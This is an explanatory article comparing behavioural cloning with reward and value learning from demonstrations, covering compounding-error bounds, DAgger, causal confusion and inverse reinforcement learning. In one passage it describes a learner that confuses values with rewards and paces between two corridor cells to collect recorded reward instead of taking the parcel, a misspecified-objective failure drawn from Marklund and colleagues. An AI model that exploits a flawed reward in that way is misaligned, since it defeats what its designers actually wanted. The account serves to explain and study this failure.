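# Learning a Policy or Learning a Value Function from Demonstrations: What Each Extracts and How Each Generalises

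## What can be learned from watching someone act?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a skill from examples of a *demonstrator* performing it. The demonstrator, whom much of the technical literature calls the expert, can be a human operator or an existing control program. Engineers use imitation mainly where good behaviour is easier to show than to specify. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, give the example of ALVINN, an early self-driving system from 1988. Its task was to drive as people do, which is hard to express as a formula for scoring a drive.

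A learner can take two different things from the same demonstrations. It can copy the actions by fitting a rule that produces the demonstrator's action in each situation. This is called *behavioural cloning*, and the fitted rule is a *clone*. Or the learner can infer what the actions were for and work out its own behaviour from that. This is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and Ng and Russell (2000) derived some of the first methods for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

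*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes cloning, which fits a policy directly to the data, from inverse reinforcement learning, which recovers a reward whose near-optimal policy imitates the demonstrator. Some methods fall between the two and learn how good each action is in the long run. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) groups these with reward inference as "value-based" imitation, because they all derive behaviour from learned rewards or values instead of fitting the actions.

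### A corridor with a parcel

The terms "policy", "reward" and "value" come from reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn by trial and error to collect reward. We can define them with a small example.

Five cells lie in a row, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, with a parcel in cell 5. The demonstrator starts in cell 2 and always steps right, so every run goes 2, 3, 4, 5. A run ends when the walker takes the parcel or reaches cell 5, and here both happen in the same step. The only reward is 1, for taking the parcel.

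The *state* is the walker's situation, here its cell number. The *actions* are a step left and a step right. The *transitions* are the rule for how an action changes the state. A step right raises the cell number by one and a step left lowers it by one, except that a step left from cell 1 leaves the walker where it is. In most real problems the transitions are probabilistic, since a wheel can slip or a gripper can miss.

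A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. The demonstrator's policy is to step right with probability 1 in every cell, including cell 1, where an observer never sees the demonstrator.

Sun and van der Schaar apply the same scheme to a language model writing text. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the transition appends that token. In their account the reward is missing, because most writing tasks have no external scorer. Anyone who watches a demonstrator is in a similar position, because a set of demonstrations typically holds pairs of states and actions but no rewards, as *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes.

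### Reward, return and value

The *reward function* gives a score for each step and states what is wanted in itself. In the corridor it is 1 for the step that takes the parcel and 0 for every other step. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a run, usually with later rewards *discounted*: a discount of 0.9 multiplies a reward by 0.9 for every step of delay. If the rewards are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the return is

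r₀ + 0.9 r₁ + 0.9² r₂ + …

A discount below 1 gives near rewards more weight than distant ones. It also keeps the sum of discounted rewards finite when a run has no end (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026), provided the rewards are bounded.

The *value function* V gives the expected return from a state under a particular policy. We can calculate the values under the demonstrator's policy by working backwards from the parcel. From cell 4 the next step takes the parcel, so V(4) = 1. From cell 3 the next step earns nothing and leads to cell 4, so V(3) = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. In the same way, V(2) = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and V(1) = 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. Each calculation uses the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state equals the expected reward of the next step plus the discounted value of the state it leads to.

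The *action-value function* Q gives the expected return from taking a particular action first and following the policy afterwards. Suppose the walker in cell 2 steps left, unlike the demonstrator, and then follows the demonstrator's policy. It lands in cell 1, so Q(2, left) = 0.9 × 0.729 = 0.656. Stepping right gives Q(2, right) = 0.81, which is about 0.15 higher because the walker reaches the parcel two steps sooner.

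| Cell | Action the observer sees | V | Q of stepping right | Q of stepping left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.656 |
| 2 | right | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.656 |
| 3 | right | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.729 |
| 4 | right | 1 | 1 | 0.81 |

These values depend on the reward, the environment and the policy. Even with the same reward function, the value of cell 2 drops from 0.81 to about 0.34 if we replace the demonstrator with a walker that tosses a coin in every cell to choose its direction. It drops only to about 0.75 if the demonstrator walks as before but the floor is slippery, so that one step in five leaves it standing still.

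### Comparing a copy with the original

The *demonstrated distribution* is how often the demonstrator visits each state, as a share of all visits. In the corridor, if we count only the cells where the demonstrator acts, it is a third each for cells 2, 3 and 4. Cell 1 is *off-distribution*, so what a learner would do there does not affect a training score averaged over the demonstrated distribution.

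Judging how close a copy is to the original requires a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A common choice is the *KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence*, which Gammelli and colleagues list among the usual training losses for clones. For two distributions p and q over the same outcomes, KL(p‖q) is the sum over all outcomes of p × log(p/q). It is zero when the distributions are the same and positive otherwise.

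The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Suppose that in cell 3 the demonstrator always steps right, while a clone steps right with probability 0.9 and left with probability 0.1. With the demonstrator as p and the clone as q, the divergence is log(1/0.9), or about 0.105 with natural logarithms. Swapping them makes it infinite, because the clone sometimes steps left and the demonstrator never does. The first order mainly penalises a clone for leaving out actions the demonstrator takes, and the second for adding actions the demonstrator does not take.

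One can also compare whole runs instead of single actions. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* treats a divergence between the demonstrator's and the clone's distributions of runs as a natural measure of imitation. If the clone has the same one-in-ten chance of a wrong step in each of cells 2, 3 and 4, the KL divergence from the demonstrator's runs to the clone's is three times 0.105, or about 0.316.

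### Three meanings of "value"

The word "value" has at least three meanings in this subject, which causes a good deal of confusion. *Expected Utilitarianism* (2020) criticises the loaded way in which AI researchers move between "utility function", "reward function", "value function", "values" and "value alignment", and the criticism seems fair.

In reinforcement learning, value is the technical quantity in the table above: the return to expect from here on.

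Writing on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want, often uses "value" to mean the reward function. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023) treats values and rewards as interchangeable, and infers a person's "values" by inferring a reward. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) describes inverse reinforcement learning as the main paradigm of "value learning" for AI, although the method outputs a reward function.

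In everyday use, a value is something a person cares about. Wynn and Sucholutsky (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, study ten aspects of human values, including ethics, honesty and fairness. They collected people's judgements of described actions and trained agents on rewards that reflected those judgements, so the rewards were proxies for the values. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explicitly separates a value from its measure. A traveller might value efficiency, and a separate function measures how efficient a trip is, for instance as the negative of its travel time. A person who fetches parcels because a neighbour cannot walk also has a value in this sense, but "the parcel is worth 1" does not record it.

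From here on, "value" means the technical quantity, V or Q. "Reward" means the score for each step, and the *inferred reward* is the reward that a learning method outputs. The phrase "what the demonstrator wants or cares about" covers the everyday sense of "value". In the alignment literature, "value learning" nearly always means trying to learn the reward or what people care about, rather than estimating V.

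The difference between reward and value affects how an assistant should help someone. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, imagine an assistant that watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. Alice may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health, in which case they have low reward and high value. An assistant that gets this right would cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second. The choice looks the same in both cases, because people choose by what they expect to follow as well as by what they enjoy at once. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* similarly objects that inverse reinforcement learning, as a model of people, recovers a person's overall preference among outcomes, and that the reward in that person's psychology is only one cause of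 that preference.

The corridor shows what can go wrong when a learner mistakes values for rewards. Cell 4 has a value of 1, but entering it earns no reward. Suppose the learner records that entering cell 4 earns 1 and entering cell 3 earns 0.9, with the parcel still worth 1. A system that maximises these recorded rewards will not take the parcel, because doing so earns 1 and ends the run, while pacing back and forth between cells 3 and 4 has a return of about 9.5.

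Marklund and colleagues prove a sharper result for an environment with three states, where mixing even a little value into the reward can lead an optimiser to the worst possible behaviour, as measured by the true reward. In their example, the rewarding state is hard to revisit, while a state that is only useful for reaching it is easy to revisit. The corridor roughly shares both features. They expect the problem to arise in many richer environments with these features, but they have proved it only for the three-state one.

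### What three learners keep

Suppose three learners watch the demonstrator walk the corridor many times, and each succeeds at what it sets out to learn.

The clone stores "right" for cells 2, 3 and 4 but has no data for cell 1. If it is a lookup table, the entry for cell 1 stays blank. If it is a neural network, it will still output an action there, but the demonstrations don't determine which one. In cells 2 to 4, the clone can act without further computation and without any information about the parcel.

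The value learner stores the numbers in the table. If it stores Q, it picks the action with the larger number. If it stores only V, it must also know the transitions to tell which neighbouring cell has the higher value. This learner knows more about cell 1 than the clone does, but only because it has used information that isn't in the walks. It calculates the 0.729 for cell 1 from the value of cell 2 and the knowledge that a step right from cell 1 leads there. The walks don't contain rewards either, so the learner must have obtained or inferred them before it could fill in any of the numbers.

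The reward learner stores one fact, that the parcel is worth 1. This is the shortest of the three records, but it takes the most computation to turn into an action. The learner needs the transitions and a planning method to compute the values and then a policy, including one for cell 1. The stored reward is also an inference, since several rewards fit the same walk.

Gammelli and colleagues illustrate the same contrast with a robot that must cross a city as quickly as possible, using example routes from an expert. A clone learns to turn right at a particular intersection, and may fail at one the expert never visited. A reward learner could learn a preference for roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and use it to plan a new route. This is a textbook illustration, not an experiment, and it assumes that the learner has found the right features of the road, but it shows why many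 researchers have hoped for more from learning the reward. The Gradient's introductory article *Learning from humans* cites Ng and Russell, who held that a reward defines a task more briefly and robustly than any policy does, and carries over better to new settings.

That claim is about the true reward, but a learner has only the inferred one. A learner may also face situations the demonstrations didn't cover, such as starting in cell 1 or finding that the parcel has moved. A system that optimises will search for whatever scores highest according to its record, as the pacing between cells 3 and 4 illustrates. Which of the three records (the copied actions, the values or the inferred reward) remains reliable in new situations, and which remains reliable when a system optimises it?

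## How does behavioural cloning work, and when do its errors grow?

Behavioural cloning treats imitation as a prediction problem. The classic early example is ALVINN, the 1988 driving system for which Dean Pomerleau trained a neural network to steer from a view of the road. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) traces the idea back further, to work by Widrow and Smith in 1964. It cites Pomerleau as evidence that cloning can work with careful engineering, and as an early source on its main weakness. Once the network is steering, the car can reach situations that the human driver never got into. Researchers call this *distributional shift*, meaning that the distribution of states a clone meets when it acts differs from the one in its training demonstrations.

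### Fitting the demonstrator's actions

Most clones train on the *log loss*. For each recorded state s and action a, the loss is log(1/π(a|s)), where π(a|s) is the probability that the clone's policy π gives to a in s. The loss is zero when this probability is 1 and rises without limit as it approaches zero. Training looks for the policy with the smallest total loss over all recorded pairs. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) points out that language models are trained on the same objective.

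Minimising the log loss is the same as *maximum likelihood estimation*, which means choosing the policy under which the recorded runs are most probable. The probability that a policy π would produce a particular run is

P(s₁) × π(a₁|s₁) × P(s₂|s₁, a₁) × π(a₂|s₂) × …

The P terms, which are the starting distribution and the transitions, belong to the environment and are the same for every candidate policy, so they don't affect which policy scores best. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the part that depends on π is minus the total log loss. This is why a clone can be trained without knowing the transitions.

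Suppose a less steady demonstrator walks the corridor and, in cell 3, steps right on nine visits and left by mistake on one. If the clone steps right there with probability q, its loss in that cell is 9 log(1/q) + log(1/(1−q)). This is about 6.9 at q = 0.5, 3.25 at q = 0.9 and 4.7 at q = 0.99. The loss is lowest at q = 0.9, the demonstrator's own frequency, so the clone learns to make the same mistake equally often.

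The sum includes only states the demonstrator visited. With many demonstrations, the average loss approaches the KL divergence from the demonstrator's action distribution to the clone's, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits, plus a constant that depends only on the demonstrator. For continuous actions such as a steering angle, engineers often minimise squared error, which is equivalent to minimising the log loss for a Gaussian with fixed variance.

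### How one mistake becomes many

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much distributional shift can increase a clone's total cost. Suppose a run lasts T steps, each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and the clone picks a wrong action with probability ε on the states the demonstrator visits. Then the clone's expected total cost exceeds the demonstrator's by at most T²ε.

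Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give an informal derivation. Assume the worst, which is that a clone is lost for the rest of the run after its first mistake. To make its first mistake at step t, the clone must get t − 1 steps right and then one wrong, which has probability ε(1−ε)^(t−1). It then pays for the remaining T − t + 1 steps. Adding up over all the steps at which the first mistake could happen gives

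ε × T + ε(1−ε) × (T−1) + … + ε(1−ε)^(T−1) × 1

Each factor (1−ε) is at most 1, so the sum is at most ε × (T + (T−1) + … + 1) = ε × T(T+1)/2, which is at most T²ε. The sum also can't exceed T, the total for failing at every step.

With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the chance of an error-free run is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. On average, the clone is lost for about 37 of the 100 steps, whereas it would lose only one if each mistake affected only its own step. The squared growth is easier to see with a lower error rate. At ε = 0.0001, the clone loses an average of 0.5 steps in a run of 100 and 2 steps in a run of 200, so doubling the length of the run quadruples the number of lost steps.

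A clone can get stuck in the corridor. If it slips left from cell 2, it lands in cell 1, where it has no data. If its network happens to output "left" there too, the clone stays against the wall permanently, whereas the demonstrator would have turned round.

Mistakes are not this damaging in every task, but in some they nearly are. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a learner predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. During training it always sees the correct previous item, but at test time it sees its own last output. The paper quotes a formula for the expected number of mistakes, which follows if each slip turns right outputs into wrong ones until another slip turns them back. For 100 items and a 1% error rate in training, the formula gives about 29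 mistakes.

### Asking the demonstrator about the learner's own states

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy is *DAgger*, short for Dataset Aggregation. It starts like ordinary cloning, with a policy trained on the demonstrator's runs. The learner then runs that policy and records the states it reaches, including those it reaches by mistake. The demonstrator labels each state with the action he or she would have taken. The learner adds the labelled states to the data, trains a new policy on all of it, and repeats. At the end it keeps the policy that does best on validation data. In the early rounds the demonstrator can take over some steps, because a poor first policy might otherwise reach states that no later policy will visit. Ross and colleagues report that giving the learner full control after the first round often works best.

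The benefit depends on u, the most that a single mistake can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. In the corridor, if each step before the parcel has a cost of 1, a wrong step adds at most two steps, so u = 2. If the clone acts for the first t steps and the demonstrator for the rest, moving the handover one step later adds at most u, and only if the clone picks a different action at that step. Over T steps, the clone's extra cost is therefore at most uTε, where ε is now its error rate on the states it visits itself.

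With T = 100, ε = 0.01 and u = 2, DAgger loses at most 2 extra steps, compared with 37 in the earlier calculation. The two error rates aren't equivalent, though, because DAgger has to reach 1% on a wider range of states. Its guarantee also assumes that a single policy in the learner's class does well on all the states collected over the rounds, and the number of rounds grows with T.

If the demonstrator can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u stays constant as runs get longer, and the bound grows only linearly in T. If there are mistakes the demonstrator cannot recover from, such as driving off a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the bound is again T²ε.

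Ross and colleagues found that DAgger outperformed the earlier methods on a racing game, where a human was the demonstrator, and on Super Mario Bros., where a planning program was. DAgger's practical drawback is that the demonstrator has to be available throughout training. De Haan and colleagues note that, for a car, it may also be impossible to put the human driver into the dangerous situations that a half-trained learner gets into.

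### Is the squared growth unavoidable?

The T²ε bound applies to a policy with a given error rate, and doesn't give the error rate a learner will reach with a given number of demonstrations. Rajaraman and colleagues found that on the example Ross and Bagnell used to show squared growth, cloning makes no errors after a single demonstrated run. So although the example contains a policy that fails badly, cloning wouldn't produce it.

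Rajaraman and colleagues therefore asked how well any learner could do with n runs in an environment with a finite number of states S. For a deterministic demonstrator, they proved that cloning falls short of the demonstrator's return by at most about S × T²/n, ignoring constant factors. They also proved that every learner falls short by about that much in some environment, even if it can query the demonstrator during its n runs, as DAgger does. In these environments, the learner is likely to reach states at test time that it never visited in training. It has no information about what the demonstrator would do there or where any action leads, so it has to guess, and wrong guesses reduce its reward for the rest of the run.

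This result is consistent with the linear bound for DAgger because the lower bound is a worst case over environments, including those in which mistakes cannot be corrected. Foster and colleagues show that, for the same kind of policy, a version of DAgger needs fewer demonstrations than cloning when mistakes are easy to correct.

Knowing exactly how actions change the state also helps. With this knowledge and a deterministic demonstrator, Rajaraman and colleagues' method can reduce the shortfall to at most about S × T^1.5/n, which divides the bound by 10 for a run of 100 steps. The method copies the demonstrator wherever there is data. Elsewhere, it chooses actions that make the learner's visits to states match the demonstrator's as closely as possible. In effect, the learner works out how to return to states in the demonstrations, which requires knowing where its actions lead.

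### When cloning escapes the penalty for long runs

Foster and colleagues reached a more favourable result by changing the assumptions. They assume that the policy is realisable, meaning that the learner's class of policies contains the demonstrator's policy exactly. They also assume that the total reward over a run lies between 0 and some number R, however long the run is. To remove the dependence on run length, the learner must in addition use the same parameters at every step, as a single neural network does, instead of fitting a separate policy for step 1, step 2 and so on. If the demonstrator is deterministic, then with probability 1 − δ a clone trained on the log loss falls short by at most

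8R × log(2M/δ) / n

where M is the number of candidate policies. T doesn't appear anywhere. With 1,000 candidates, R = 1, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the shortfall is at most about 0.085 for runs of ten steps or ten thousand. (Neural networks have infinitely many settings, and there the authors replace M with other measures of complexity.)

The proof counts runs instead of steps. Until the clone and the demonstrator first disagree, they pass through the same states. The chance that a run contains a disagreement is therefore the same whichever of them is acting, and the learner can estimate it from the demonstrator's states alone. A run with a disagreement loses at most R, whatever the clone does afterwards. Log-loss training reduces the share of such runs in proportion to 1/n. In the earlier calculation, ε stayed at 0.01 however long the run was, so an error became almost certain in a long enough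 run. Under Foster and colleagues' assumptions, however, the error rate per step has to shrink as the demonstrated runs get longer, if the errors are spread evenly across steps.

The guarantee weakens if any of these assumptions fails. If every step can earn up to 1, then R = T and the shortfall grows linearly with T. If the learner also fits a separate policy for each step, log M grows with T too, and the shortfall grows with T², as in Rajaraman and colleagues' result. If the demonstrator acts partly at random, the worst-case shortfall shrinks only as 1/√n, and with rewards at every step the learner needs on the order of T² runs to do well. If even the best policy in the class errs at some rate on the demonstrator's states, those errors can again add a shortfall that grows with T.

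Under the same assumptions, no method that queries the demonstrator can improve on log-loss cloning for every policy class. Querying will probably still help in practice, partly because it can reduce what the learner has to represent.

To keep their experiments close to the theory, they trained a demonstrator by reinforcement learning for Walker2d, a simulated walking figure, and for the Atari game BeamRider. They then trained a clone from fresh random weights with the same network architecture, so that the demonstrator's policy was realisable. They also rescaled the rewards so that longer runs weren't worth more. The clone's shortfall didn't grow with the length of the run, and in BeamRider it shrank slightly. It did grow in a task where a model had to close a sequence of open brackets in the right order. They attribute this to the demonstrator's policy, which needed a more complex network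 as the sequences got longer.

These results show that long runs don't by themselves make cloning fail. They are weaker evidence about policies cloned from humans, because nobody can check that the network can represent the human's policy, and people rarely act the same way twice.

### Continuous actions

Foster and colleagues' bound for deterministic demonstrators depends on the clone matching the demonstrator's action exactly in most runs. Exact matching is a reasonable requirement for a move in a board game or a word in a sentence, but not for a steering angle, where turning the wheel by 2.001 degrees instead of 2 counts as an error. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that this difference is serious. A learner can approximate a well-behaved function of one variable to within about 1/n from n examples and still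 have no chance of matching its value exactly at a new point, so what matters for continuous actions is whether small errors stay small.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that a clone's errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, T, even when the system is *stable*, meaning that the effect of a nudge dies away exponentially both when nobody acts and when the demonstrator is in control. In their setting, the demonstrator's policy is smooth and deterministic, and the learner doesn't know the transitions and can't interact with the system. If the clone is also smooth, has no memory and adds at most a fixed kind of noise to its actions, then in the worst case its error when it acts is at least 1.05^T times the best achievable training error, up to a constant and a cap. That factor is about 130 for T = 100 and about 17,000 for T = 200.

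The proof uses two systems that a learner can't tell apart from the demonstrations. Each has two coordinates, and the informative demonstrations move only along the second. A clone that matches them still has to choose a, which sets how strongly it reacts to the first coordinate. In one version of the construction, each step multiplies a small error in the first coordinate by 1.4 + a in one system and by a − 0.9 in the other. The demonstrator knows which system it is in, so it sets a to −1.4 in the first or 0.9 in the second, which removes the error in one step. The clone doesn't know, and its best compromise is a = −0.25, which makes the error grow by 15% a step in both systems. After 50 steps the error is about a thousand times larger.

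Both systems would have stayed stable with no control action. But the first is stable because of a link between its two coordinates, and the demonstrator's actions cancel that link. A clone that copies those actions also cancels the link, without having learned which actions would then keep the system stable.

The result covers any method that learns from the demonstrations alone and returns such a policy. That includes methods that infer a reward without interacting with the environment, and even methods that are given the true costs. Learning a reward instead of a policy therefore doesn't by itself protect against growing errors. The learner also needs to know, or find out, how the system responds to its actions.

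Simchowitz and colleagues identify several ways out:

- If the learner knows the transitions, it can consider only policies that keep the system stable.
- If the demonstrator's states are spread widely enough, for example because random noise pushes the demonstrator around, plain cloning works, with an error that grows only polynomially in T. The demonstrator must still keep the system stable.
- The clone can use a more complex policy. With *action chunking* it commits to several actions at a time before looking at the state again. A *diffusion policy* generates actions by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, so its randomness can vary with the state.

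On the system from their proof, plain cloning did badly, a diffusion policy did better, and executing chunks of four or eight actions improved it further. As plain cloning trained, its error when the policy was run rose while its error on held-out demonstrations fell. Random actions eventually beat every learned policy, because the system is stable if left alone. These results are good evidence that the mechanism is real, but the system was designed to bring it out. Foster and colleagues saw no growth in error with run length on Walker2d, which also has continuous actions.

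In some environments where the system is unstable without control, every kind of policy learned from demonstrations alone fails, even the more complex ones, and the error can double with each step.

The table sets out the main results for a run of T steps and n demonstrations, leaving out factors that don't depend on either.

| Result | Main assumptions | Growth of the extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell | error rate ε on the demonstrator's states | at most T²ε |
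| Ross and colleagues, DAgger | error rate ε on the learner's own states; a mistake costs at most u to repair | at most uTε |
| Rajaraman and colleagues | finite states, a separate policy for each step, worst-case environment | T²/n, even with querying |
| Foster and colleagues | realisable policy shared across steps, deterministic demonstrator | none if total reward is bounded; T/n if every step earns reward |
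| Simchowitz and colleagues | continuous actions, unknown but stable system, smooth and simple clone | exponential in T, up to a cap |
| Simchowitz and colleagues, wide data | continuous actions, well-spread demonstrations, demonstrator keeps the system stable | polynomial in T |

In practice, the risk of cloning a task depends less on its length than on whether mistakes can be corrected, whether the clone can represent the demonstrator's policy, and how much information the demonstrations contain about states slightly off the usual path.

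### When the clone relies on the wrong cue

Besides accidental errors, a clone can make systematic ones by predicting the demonstrator's actions from something that doesn't cause them. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine call this *causal misidentification*, though it is now better known as *causal confusion*.

"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. One clone trains on images that include the dashboard, and another trains on the same images with the dashboard masked. In the recordings, the light is an excellent predictor of braking, because a driver who is braking now was usually braking a moment ago. The first clone can therefore achieve a low loss by braking whenever the light is on. On the road, it never starts to brake, because the light stays off until the car brakes. The second clone has less information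 but drives well, because it has to look for pedestrians.

De Haan and colleagues also tested the idea behind this thought experiment on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. They gave one set of clones an extra input showing the demonstrator's previous action, which in the games was a small symbol in a corner of the screen. The other clones had the same architecture and trained on the same demonstrations without that information. Both sets predicted held-out demonstrations almost perfectly, but the clones with the extra input earned less reward when they had to act. Some caught up only with many more demonstrations, and others never did. In Pong, the clone with the extra input predicted held-out demonstrations better than the other clone but still played worse.

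The researchers added that cue on purpose, but driving offers a natural version of it. A car's recent path is useful information for a driver, and it also gives away what the driver just did. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results by Wang and colleagues, who trained clones to drive in a realistic video game with and without this history:

| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
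| Prediction error on held-out demonstrations (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The clone with history predicted the demonstrator's actions better than the one without history, but drove only about half as far. The collision counts vary too much to be conclusive on their own, but all three driving measures were worse with history. Several other groups had also found that history made driving clones worse, but had not identified this cause.

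Held-out demonstrations can't reveal the problem, because they come from the same demonstrator and the misleading cue predicts the demonstrator's actions just as well in them. An average error rate can also hide it. Suppose each run of 100 steps contains one moment when the driver starts to brake, and a clone that repeats the previous action misses only that moment. The clone fails in every run even though its error rate is only 1%.

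Statistical tests on the recordings don't help much either. In one of the control tasks, de Haan and colleagues measured how much information each input carried about the demonstrator's action. The two true causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits, and the misleading cue carried 0.654. After they accounted for the previous state and action, all three carried almost nothing, so someone using a standard test would have concluded that none was a cause.

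To find out what an action depends on, someone has to intervene, for example by switching the brake light on by hand and seeing whether the driver brakes. De Haan and colleagues intervened indirectly. They trained a single network that could work with any subset of the inputs, ran it with different subsets, and kept the subset that earned the highest return. On the two control tasks, this found the true causes within tens of runs, but it requires a score for each complete run, which pure imitation doesn't have. Asking the demonstrator about selected states also worked on those tasks, with far fewer queries than DAgger needed, but it failed on the Atari games.

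Later remedies need less interaction with the environment or the demonstrator. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) specifically addresses clones that repeat the previous action, using a method that needs no access to the environment during training. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) vary the state in which a run starts and use the results to decide which inputs to hide from the clone. Their method needs no rewards or further questions to the demonstrator. They prove that, under certain assumptions, it never hides an input that influences the demonstrator. They applied it to two small simulated systems, a balancing pole and a reaching arm.

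The driving results above come from models of 2019 or earlier, so they don't establish whether today's much larger driving and robotics models have the same problem. More varied demonstrations should help, because they contain more moments when the cue and the true cause don't occur together. There is no obvious reason why training a larger network on the same recordings would stop it from relying on a cue that lowers its loss.

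De Haan and colleagues also tested *generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL), which lets the learner act in the environment and trains it until its runs resemble the demonstrator's. A learner that never brakes produces runs very unlike the demonstrator's, however well it predicts single actions. GAIL avoided the confusion in a simulated hopping task, where the extra input made no significant difference to its performance. But it needed about 1,500 runs in the environment, and it never did better than chance on the Atari games.

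## How is a reward or value function inferred from demonstrations?

GAIL belongs to a family of methods that infer a reward behind the demonstrator's actions, or at least train the learner as if there were one. Most of them run in a loop, which Gammelli and colleagues divide into two coupled steps. The learner works out how to behave under its current estimate of the reward, then compares that behaviour with the demonstrations and adjusts the estimate. The methods differ mainly in what they compare and in how they choose among the many rewards that fit the demonstrations.

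### Rewards that make the demonstrator optimal

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* assumes that the demonstrator's policy is optimal. A candidate reward must then satisfy, for every state s and every action a,

Q(s, demonstrated action) ≥ Q(s, a)

where Q is the action-value under the candidate reward and the demonstrator's policy. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives a simpler form of this condition for rewards that depend only on the state. The reward of the current state is the same whichever action the demonstrator takes, so it cancels, and the demonstrated action only has to lead to the states with the highest expected value.

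A reward of zero everywhere passes this test, because it makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell therefore added a preference for rewards that set the demonstrated actions clearly apart from the alternatives. When the whole policy is known and the states are few, their method maximises

Σₛ [Q(s, demonstrated action) − the highest other Q(s, a)] − λ × Σₛ |R(s)|

subject to the inequalities above and a cap on the size of each reward. The λ term favours simple rewards, with few non-zero entries. With the demonstrator's policy fixed, every Q is a linear function of the rewards, so a standard linear-programming solver can find the answer.

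In the corridor, the true reward passes by a clear margin. Stepping right is better than stepping left by about 0.07 in cell 1 and 0.19 in cell 4. But with a small λ, the method would add a penalty for entering cell 1, because that widens the gap in cells 1 and 2. The preference for wide gaps is a convenient tie-breaker, but nothing in the demonstrator's behaviour supports it.

### Matching feature counts

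Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for a policy that does as well as the demonstrator under the true reward, without trying to identify that reward. They describe each state by k known *features*, numbers between 0 and 1, and assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of them, R(s) = w · φ(s), where the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1. For a driver, the features might indicate whether the car is in the right lane and whether it has just hit something.

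Their central quantity is the *feature expectation* of a policy π, which is a discounted count of how often each feature occurs:

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

Here γ is the discount. The weights are the same at every step, so they come out of the sum, and the expected return of π is w · μ(π). If the learner's policy has feature expectations within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, then by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

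|w · μ(learner) − w · μ(demonstrator)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(learner) − μ(demonstrator)‖ ≤ ε

This holds for every allowed w, so the learner doesn't need to identify the true one. Suppose the demonstrator's counts are 6.00 for the right lane and 0.30 for collisions, and the learner's are 5.92 and 0.36. The distance between the two pairs is 0.1, so the two returns differ by at most 0.1, whether collisions have a negative, positive or zero weight.

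To find such a policy, the algorithm starts from an arbitrary one and repeats the following:

1. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the demonstrator outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin.
2. Stop if that margin is at most ε.
3. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to compute the best policy for those weights, count its features and add it to the collection.

When the loop ends, a person can inspect the collection and pick a policy. Alternatively, the learner can draw a policy at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the average counts close to the demonstrator's. Abbeel and Ng proved that the loop stops after a limited number of rounds. The number of demonstrations required depends on the number of features but not on the number of states. If the features miss part of the reward, the learner's loss grows in proportion to the size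 of that part.

The test was a grid of 16,384 cells divided into 64 regions, a few of which carried a reward. The method approached the demonstrator's performance after a few demonstrated runs, while simple forms of copying needed far more. The gap is partly due to an uneven comparison, since one copying method was a lookup table that acted at random in any cell absent from the demonstrations, and the reward learner was given the exact transition model.

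In a driving simulator, one of the authors demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each, and the learner recognisably reproduced all five. The learned weight on collisions was −0.077 for a "nice" driver and +0.234 for a "nasty" one who was trying to hit other cars. The learner trained on the nasty style collided slightly more than its teacher, with a collision feature expectation of 0.133 compared with 0.117.

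### Is matching counts still imitation?

Paul Christiano, in *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, argues that this method is a form of imitation, like cloning, even though it uses rewards and reinforcement learning. The weights in step 1 act as a classifier that distinguishes the demonstrator's behaviour from the learner's attempts so far, and step 3 searches for a policy whose behaviour it will classify as the demonstrator's. A learner that succeeds will never outperform the demonstrator, and it will reproduce every quirk that a linear function of the features can detect. If the demonstrator brakes too often and there is a feature for braking, the learner will also brake too often.

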